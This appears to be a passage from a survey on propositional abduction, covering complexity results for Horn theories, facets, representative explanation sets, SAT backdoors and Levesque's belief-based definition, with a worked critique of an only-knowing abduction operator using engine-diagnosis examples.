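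Checking for minimum size also requires ruling out rivals, but once the smallest possible size is known, every candidate can be checked against it. With levels, two explanations may differ on level 1 without either containing the other, so each has to be compared with its own rivals. Counting the hypotheses on each level would avoid this, because a program could find the lowest possible count for level 1, then for level 2, and so on. Removing hypotheses one at a time is also not enough to test the minimality of the cautious explanations of inconsistent data in the section on consistency, so checking them can require a search through smaller sets.

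### Why Horn theories can still be hard

Finding an explanation is NP-complete for Horn theories, even though their entailment tests are fast. A translation from the problem of testing whether a set of clauses is consistent shows why, and every sentence it uses has the same form as one in the engine theory. For each atom x, the translation has two hypotheses, "x is true" and "x is false", and a sentence that forbids them together, as the engine theory forbids a mixture that is both rich and lean. For each clause, it adds a symptom and, for each hypothesis that would make the clause true, a rule from that hypothesis to the symptom. If all the symptoms have occurred, an explanation has to choose values for the atoms that make every clause true, so one exists exactly when the clauses are consistent.

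The problem is hard because there are many symptoms as well as prohibitions. With only one symptom and at most two literals per clause, each chain of rules starts from a single hypothesis, so a program can test the hypotheses one at a time. Thomas and Vollmer list theories with two-literal clauses among the polynomial cases when the observation is one atom, but not when it is a conjunction of literals.

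The negation of an atom can also be harder to explain than the atom itself. Eiter and Makino consider a Horn theory in which every atom may serve as a hypothesis. A program can find an explanation for an atom such as `overheating`, other than the atom itself, in polynomial time. But they proved that deciding whether the negation of `overheating` has an explanation made of atoms is NP-complete.

The list of hypotheses also affects how hard it is to generate many explanations. Selman and Levesque had conjectured that producing even as many explanations as there are atoms is NP-hard in a Horn theory. Eiter and Makino refuted this, assuming that P and NP differ, with a resolution-based algorithm. The time it takes to find each new explanation grows only polynomially with the size of the theory and the number found so far. But the algorithm may output sets such as `{rich, overheating}`, which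 are no use to a mechanic who wants only faults from the list. There may be exponentially many of these before the first explanation that the list permits. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can produce all the explanations from a restricted list in time polynomial in the combined size of the problem and the answer.

Storing a Horn theory in another way can remove this obstacle. If two situations satisfy a Horn theory, so does the situation in which exactly the atoms true in both are true. One can therefore store only the characteristic models, the situations that do not arise from others in this way. To explain `overheating`, a program goes through the stored situations in which the engine overheats. For each, it assumes every listed hypothesis that is true there and checks whether all the stored situations that satisfy those assumptions also have the engine overheating. If the check succeeds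 even once, the program has an explanation, and if it never does, there is none. This takes polynomial time in the length of the stored list, but the list can be exponentially longer than the clauses. (Levesque's account of belief gives another fast case, which the next section describes.)

### Looking at the whole set of explanations

Relevance and necessity give some information about all the explanations without listing them. Schmidt and colleagues study facets, the hypotheses that occur in some subset-minimal explanation but not in all of them. In their example, a sailor finds nobody out for the usual Wednesday race. A Wednesday with calm weather would explain this, and so would a Wednesday with a storm. Wednesday is necessary, and the calm and the storm are facets. In their theory it also rains on Wednesdays, but rain plays no part in cancelling the race. Without minimality, rain would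 also count as a facet, because one could add it to either explanation.

In the engine problem, the facets are low oil and low water, so these are the faults worth checking when a mechanic wants to choose between the explanations. Testing the mixture would not help, since both explanations include `rich`.

Schmidt and colleagues found that deciding whether a hypothesis is a facet is often not much harder than deciding whether an explanation exists. One exception is definite Horn theories, where existence and necessity are easy to decide but relevance is not. Deciding whether there are two explanations that differ by at least a given number of hypotheses is harder, and is NP-hard even when the theory contains only rules of the form `x → y`.

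Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues (2026), in *Representative Sets in Propositional Abduction*, ask instead whether a few explanations can stand for all of them. In their medical example, a weakened immune system (a) causes a high fever when it occurs with a bacterial infection (b), a viral infection (c) or severe environmental stress (d). The patient cannot have both infections. The fever has five explanations:

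| Explanation | Subset-minimal? | Distance from `{a, d}` | Distance from `{a, b}` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{a, b}` | yes | 2 | 0 |
| `{a, c}` | yes | 2 | 2 |
| `{a, d}` | yes | 0 | 2 |
| `{a, b, d}` | no | 1 | 1 |
| `{a, c, d}` | no | 1 | 3 |

The distance between two explanations is the number of hypotheses that occur in exactly one of them. A set of explanations is k-representative if every explanation is within distance k of some member of the set. For k = 2, `{a, d}` alone represents all five explanations, but `{a, b}` alone does not, because its distance from `{a, c, d}` is 3. Any one of the three minimal explanations represents the other two.

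A doctor could not safely rely on this representative, because `{a, d}` mentions neither infection, and bacterial and viral infections need different treatment. Distance counts differences between explanations without regard to their importance. Facets are more useful to the doctor here because they identify b, c and d as open questions.

Checking whether a given set is representative is Π₂ᴾ-complete. An explanation too far from every member of the set proves that the set is not representative. Schmidt and colleagues found few kinds of theory for which the check is easy, although the increase in complexity over ordinary abduction was often smaller than they had expected.

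### From the worst case to practice

All these results concern the worst case over every possible theory. Σ₂ᴾ-completeness means that no program can be fast on all general theories unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to P. It doesn't predict how long a program will take on a particular theory, such as one manufacturer's model of an engine. The hard cases in the proofs encode arbitrary logical puzzles, which a real set of diagnostic rules may never resemble.

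The complexity classes affect which tools a programmer can use. A program can translate an NP problem into a single set of clauses of polynomial size and pass it to a SAT solver. No such translation exists in general for a Σ₂ᴾ problem, assuming the levels of the polynomial hierarchy differ. The programmer can instead use a solver for quantified formulas, which can express "for some X, for every Y" directly. But Ignatiev and colleagues report that these solvers cope less well with large problems. A version of the hitting-set method that used such a solver solved none of their test problems. Replacing each quantified question with two ordinary SAT calls worked much better, even though the number of calls can grow exponentially.

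A theory may also become easy once the values of a few atoms are fixed. Such a set of atoms is called a backdoor, and *Backdoors to Abduction* (Pfandler, Rümmele and Szeider, 2013) uses it to translate general abduction into SAT. Suppose a theory has a thousand Horn clauses and one non-Horn clause, `low_oil ∨ low_water`. If `low_oil` is true, that clause is satisfied, and if it is false, the clause reduces to `low_water`. Either way the remaining theory is Horn, so `low_oil` alone is a backdoor. The translation time may grow steeply with the size of the backdoor, but it grows only polynomially with the size of the theory.

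*A Fine-Grained Complexity View on Propositional Abduction* (2025) studies how much faster than exhaustive search a program can be when it cannot be polynomial. It presents algorithms and rules out further improvement for many restricted kinds of theory. The lower bounds depend on the exponential-time hypothesis or its strong form, which is roughly the assumption that no method for testing whether clauses are consistent does substantially better in the worst case than trying every situation. An algorithm that takes 1.5ⁿ steps instead of 2ⁿ is still exponential, but with forty atoms it takes about eleven million steps instead of about a trillion.

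## Abduction defined by what an agent believes

The tests described so far assume a reasoner who sees everything that follows from the theory, however long the derivation. Mechanics do not reason that far, and a program that does may need exponential time. In 1989 Levesque replaced the theory with an agent's beliefs. What counts as an explanation then depends on what the agent believes and how much it infers from those beliefs.

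### Levesque's definition

Let `B` stand for "the agent believes that". A sentence φ explains an observation M to an agent if two conditions hold:

- `B(φ → M)`: the agent believes that φ implies M.
- `¬B¬φ`: the agent does not believe that φ is false.

The first condition replaces entailment and the second replaces consistency. "The oil is low" explains overheating to a mechanic who believes that low oil causes it. It does not explain overheating to a car owner who has never heard of the connection, or to a driver who has just read the dipstick and believes that the oil is full.

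Levesque then prefers simpler explanations, using his earlier comparison, in which φ is simpler than ψ if φ's literals are a proper subset of ψ's. In Merziger's presentation, an explanation is minimal if no simpler sentence also explains M, and the full answer is the disjunction of all the minimal explanations.

### Implicit and explicit belief

The definition does not specify what it means to believe something. In the usual formal models, which go back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. Levesque had already objected to these models in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984). He kept their notion of belief, calling it implicit belief, and added a weaker one, explicit belief, that is easier to compute.

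An agent implicitly believes whatever is true in every situation in which the theory is true. To define explicit belief, Levesque adds situations in which an atom and its negation may both be true, though at least one of them always is. The agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is true in every situation, including these, in which the theory is true. Because a sentence has to hold in more situations, the agent explicitly believes less than it implicitly believes.

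Take the two rules `leak → low_water` and `low_water → overheating`. Someone who holds both implicitly believes `leak → overheating`, but does not explicitly believe it, because of this odd situation:

| Statement | Is it true? | Is its negation true? |
|---|---|---|
| There is a leak | yes | no |
| The water is low | yes | yes |
| The engine is overheating | no | yes |

The first rule holds here because the water is low, and the second holds because the water is also not low. But there is a leak without overheating, so `leak → overheating` fails. The agent therefore cannot chain two rules together under explicit belief.

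When the theory consists of clauses, explicit belief in a clause can be checked by lookup. The agent explicitly believes a clause if that clause contains all the literals of some clause in the theory, or if it contains both an atom and its negation.

### Three theorems

With implicit belief, Levesque's definition becomes the standard one. Believing `φ → M` means that the theory T entails it, so T and φ together entail M. Not believing ¬φ means that T does not entail ¬φ, so φ is consistent with T. Levesque proved that in this case the minimal explanations of an atom are exactly the answers of an ATMS, a program that labels each atom with minimal sets of assumptions.

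Those answers can take exponential time to compute, and the proof relies on questions that have exponentially many answers. *Abductive and Default Reasoning*, a follow-up study, found that asking for a single explanation helps only a little. A program can find some non-trivial explanation quickly, but finding one that uses only a given set of hypotheses is NP-hard.

Explicit belief gives a faster procedure. To explain an observation that is a single clause, a program goes through the theory once:

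1. It picks out each clause that shares a literal with the observation.
2. It removes the shared literals from that clause.
3. It negates what is left.

For `overheating`, removing the observation from the clause `¬low_oil ∨ overheating` leaves `¬low_oil`, so the program returns its negation, `low_oil`. Levesque's second theorem concerns this kind of abduction, which takes time proportional to the size of the knowledge base multiplied by the size of the observed clause. A knowledge base with 10,000 literals and an observation with three would require about 30,000 comparisons.

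In the engine example, this limited reasoning misses no explanations. Every fault is one rule away from its symptom, so the program finds `rich` for the fuel consumption and `lean`, `low_oil` and `low_water` for the overheating. Combining them gives the usual two minimal explanations, since a single sentence of the theory rules out `{rich, lean}`. The time limit applies only when the observation is a single clause, because the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of symptoms.

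When asked to explain the overheating, the program finds `low_water → overheating` and returns `low_water`. It skips `leak → low_water` because that rule does not mention overheating. A leak is an explanation under implicit belief, but not under explicit belief, because the explicit believer does not believe that a leak implies overheating, as the first condition requires.

Explicit belief can also allow an explanation that the theory rules out. Suppose low oil turns on a warning light, and the light is off. Together, these two sentences imply that the oil is not low, but the explicit believer does not combine them, so low oil still counts as an explanation of the overheating.

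Levesque's third theorem connects the two kinds of belief. An agent implicitly believes a sentence exactly when repeated limited abduction, starting from that sentence, eventually produces something that the agent explicitly believes. The conditional `leak → overheating` needs only one round. Treated as the thing to explain, it has these two explanations among others:

- The water is low. The engine then overheats, so the conditional is true.
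- The water is not low. There is then no leak, so the conditional is again true.

The disjunction of the explanations includes "the water is low or it is not", which the agent explicitly believes because it is a tautology. This ordinary proof by cases, carried out by abduction, shows that the agent implicitly believed the conditional all along.

Repeating the process can also recover the missed explanation, since `low_water` is itself explained by `leak`. The total work cannot always be small, because deciding what an agent implicitly believes is as hard as deciding entailment. But the agent can stop after any round, so the user can set the amount of reasoning.

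### Knowing only the theory

Levesque's second condition concerns what an agent does not believe, and we cannot infer that from a list of things the agent does believe. If we are told only that a mechanic knows the five engine sentences, we cannot rule out that the mechanic also knows that the oil is full. Levesque's 1990 logic of only-knowing has an operator for "this is all that the agent knows". Molick and Belle extended this logic with an operator for abduction.

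Their models consist of states, each of which makes every atom true or false, and a relation of accessibility. The states accessible from a state w are those that the agent considers possible at w. The three operators work as follows:

- `Kφ` (the agent knows φ) is true at w if φ is true in every accessible state.
- `Oφ` (the agent only-knows φ) is true at w if the accessible states are exactly those in which φ is true.
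- `Aφ` (the agent knows φ by abduction) is true at w if there is some α such that `Oα` and `K(φ → α)` are both true at w.

Six atoms describe the engine, so it has 64 possible states. If the model contains all of them and the mechanic only-knows the five sentences, the accessible states are the 23 in which all five sentences hold. The oil is low in ten of these, so the mechanic does not know that the oil is full. This conclusion would not follow if we were told just that the mechanic knows the five sentences, rather than only-knows them.

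### An operator that accepts every hypothesis

The clause for `A` does not do what Molick and Belle intend. Suppose that the agent only-knows some α. Then:

1. By the clause for `O`, α is true in every accessible state.
2. A conditional is true whenever its "then" part is true, so `φ → α` is true in every accessible state, whatever φ is.
3. `K(φ → α)` is therefore true, and so is `Aφ`.

Whether an agent knows φ by abduction, written `Aφ`, thus does not depend on φ. If some sentence describes exactly the accessible states, the agent only-knows that sentence and knows every sentence by abduction, including contradictions. If no sentence does, `Aφ` is false for every φ.

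This contradicts the paper's theorem that φ is consistent with the agent's knowledge base if `Aφ` is true. The theorem requires a finite set of only-known implications, and the single rule `low_oil → overheating` is such a set. With this rule as the knowledge base, the argument above shows that the mechanic knows by abduction that the oil is both low and not low, which is inconsistent with any knowledge base. Under the same theorem, φ alone should not entail the observation, but a contradiction entails every observation. The proof assumes that if φ is inconsistent with the knowledge base, then the knowledge base contains ¬φ. This assumption fails for hypotheses that contradict themselves and for those that conflict only with several sentences taken together.

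Molick and Belle nearly identify the problem themselves. They want `Aφ` to guarantee that the agent does not know φ to be false, but they concede that this fails even in S5 models, where accessibility divides the states into groups whose members are all accessible from one another. They offer two remedies.

One remedy is to use a smaller model that keeps only the states in which the knowledge base holds and φ is not false. If φ is a contradiction, there are no such states, so no smaller model exists. When φ is an ordinary hypothesis, such as that the oil is low, the remedy deletes every state in which the oil is full. The mechanic then knows that the oil is low, rather than merely supposing it as abduction requires.

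The other remedy ranks the states by plausibility and replaces `φ → α` with a weaker conditional, which only requires α to be true in the most plausible accessible states where φ is true. But α is true in all the accessible states, so it is true in those. At least in S5 models, where moving to an accessible state makes no new states accessible, the revised operator also accepts everything.

One of the paper's proofs reads `O` differently, treating `Oα` as true when α holds in at least one accessible state. This reading does not solve the problem, because any tautology can then serve as α. A tautology holds in every state, and every hypothesis implies it.

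The operator also fails on an example that Molick and Belle use to show that new information can make an agent withdraw an abduction. The example starts with a single state, in which the patient has a fever and flu but no cold. The agent only-knows "flu", and "fever" implies "flu" in that state, so the agent knows "fever" by abduction. (The roles look reversed, since one would expect flu to explain the fever.) Molick and Belle then add an accessible state in which the patient has a fever and a cold but no flu, and conclude that the abduction of "fever" no longer holds. It still holds, because the clause allows a new choice of α. If both states are accessible, the agent only-knows "fever", which "fever" implies. If only the new state is accessible, the agent only-knows "cold", and "fever" implies "cold" in that state.

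*Tableau Calculus for Only-knowing and Abduction*, by Molick and Furtado, repeats the clause for `A` but reverses the conditional in its proof rule, which derives `Oα` and `K(α → φ)` from `Aφ`. Since α is true in every accessible state, φ must be true there too, so the agent knows φ, which would turn abduction into deduction. The rule also conflicts with the clause it is supposed to match. Under the clause, an agent can know a contradiction by abduction, and the rule would then derive that the agent knows the contradiction outright. The soundness proof therefore cannot be right for the clause as printed.

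### What a repair would need

The clause for `A` has no separate term for the observation. `O` makes α everything the agent knows, so `K(φ → α)` requires the hypothesis to imply something the agent already knows. This is the familiar problem of an observation that already follows from the theory. Levesque's definition keeps M separate from the agent's beliefs, so it avoids the problem as long as the agent does not yet believe M.

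A repaired operator would therefore relate a hypothesis φ to a named observation M. For an agent who only-knows the theory, it would require:

- `¬KM`: the agent does not already know the observation.
- `K(φ → M)`: the agent knows that the hypothesis implies it.
- `¬K¬φ`: the agent does not know the hypothesis to be false.

The last two are Levesque's conditions for implicit belief. With both engine symptoms as M, they give the expected results on the 23 accessible states, while the printed operator accepts every row:

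| Hypothesis | Accessible states where it is true | Of these, states with both symptoms | Repaired operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and low oil | 2 | 2 | accepts |
| Rich | 5 | 4 | rejects |
| Low oil | 10 | 6 | rejects |
| Rich and lean | 0 | 0 | rejects |

The model must also contain every possible state, as in Levesque's logic. Molick and Belle allow any set of states, so a model may have no low-oil states. In such a model, a mechanic could only-know the five sentences and still know that the oil is full.

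The theory has to go under a single `O` as well. In the medical example from the section on the parts of the problem, the doctor only-knows each diagnostic rule separately, and also only-knows that the patient has a cough and a fever. If an agent only-knows two sentences, each is true in exactly the accessible states, so both are true in the same states. But if the patient is healthy, the rule "a cold causes a cough" is true, because the patient has no cold, while the sentence about the symptoms is false. The model therefore cannot contain a state in which the patient is healthy. The doctor should instead only-know the rules joined by "and", with the symptoms left out because they are the observation.

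A repair would also require giving up another of the paper's results, that an agent who knows φ by abduction and knows ψ by abduction also knows "φ and ψ" by abduction. For example, a lean mixture explains overheating, and so does a rich mixture with low oil, but the mixture cannot be both lean and rich.

### The selection rules

Molick and Belle add three rules for choosing among sets of hypotheses: subset-minimality, minimum size (which they call cardinality selection), and priority numbers, with lower numbers first.

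They illustrate the rules with a patient who has a fever, a sore throat and a headache. Strep throat implies the fever and the sore throat, a common cold implies a sore throat or a cough, and allergies imply a headache or itchy eyes. They compare `{allergies, strep}` with `{cold, strep}`, which the first two rules cannot separate. They therefore give allergies priority 1, strep 2 and the cold 3, and select `{allergies, strep}`. Under ordinary entailment, however, neither set is an explanation, because the cold and strep do not account for the headache and allergies might cause only itchy eyes.

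As written, the priority rule also selects no explanation. It ranks one set at or above another if some member of the first has a number no higher than some member of the second, and it rejects a set if any explanation ranks at or above it. Every explanation ranks at or above itself, so the rule rejects them all. Eiter and Gottlob's level-by-level comparison does not have this fault.

Subset and cardinality selection can differ even for a finite knowledge base, although Molick and Belle remark that they always coincide. Given the rules `a → m` and `b ∧ c → m`, the set `{b, c}` is a subset-minimal explanation of `m`, but `{a}` is smaller. The remark seems to come from a lemma stating that any set which entails the observation in the most plausible states is subset-minimal. Hepatitis with migraine is a counterexample to the lemma, since the pair entails jaundice in every state that the theory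 allows, but the migraine is superfluous. The proof assumes that if a smaller set of hypotheses is enough, there must be a corresponding state that is more plausible, but the definitions do not link the plausibility of a state to the number of hypotheses.

### What an account based on beliefs adds

When the definition works, it can represent differences between people that a shared theory leaves out. To explain the overheating to an owner who doesn't know that low oil makes engines overheat, a mechanic has to state that rule as well as the fact that the oil is low. Choosing between implicit and explicit belief also lets the definition represent how much reasoning each person does.

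Brachman and Levesque point out that the same procedure can also find what an agent would learn from being told something. An agent who is told α learns β exactly when ¬β is an explanation of ¬α. To find out what a mechanic would learn from hearing about a leak, a program explains the absence of a leak. One explanation is that the water is not low, because a leak would have lowered it. The mechanic would thus learn that the water is low.

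Levesque's definition is less helpful once the agent believes the observation, because every hypothesis the agent does not disbelieve then counts as an explanation. In *But Not Because You Said So!* (Bayerkuhnlein, Özçep and Wolter, 2026), the agent never stores the observation itself. The agent has a base of firm beliefs and a separate stock of tentative hypotheses. When it hears an observation, the agent adds hypotheses that would explain the observation, which then follows from the base without being in it. The explanation and the observation therefore remain distinct after the agent has accepted both.

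One of their examples fits the engine. The firm beliefs are that a lean mixture causes overheating and that a rich mixture is not lean. The tentative hypotheses are that the mixture is lean, that it is rich, and that a rich mixture causes overheating. The engine overheats, and there are three explanations:

- The mixture is lean.
- The mixture is lean, and a rich mixture causes overheating.
- The mixture is rich, and a rich mixture causes overheating.

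An agent who settles on one of these adds all of it to the base. An agent who cannot decide adds only what the remaining candidates share. If the first two remain, the agent adds the lean mixture, and the overheating follows. If the last two remain, the agent adds only the rule about rich mixtures, which does not entail the overheating. An agent can therefore have several good explanations of an observation and still not believe it. Bayerkuhnlein and colleagues accept this as a consequence of caution, but it is strange here because the mechanic can see from the needle that the engine is overheating.

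If the firm beliefs block every explanation, the agent suspends some of them, making them tentative, and looks again. For example, a mechanic who was sure that the oil was full could reconsider that belief. The method assumes that the hypotheses can explain the observation without the firm beliefs. The four engine faults entail overheating only when combined with the rules, so whoever sets up the problem would have to list the rules as hypotheses too.
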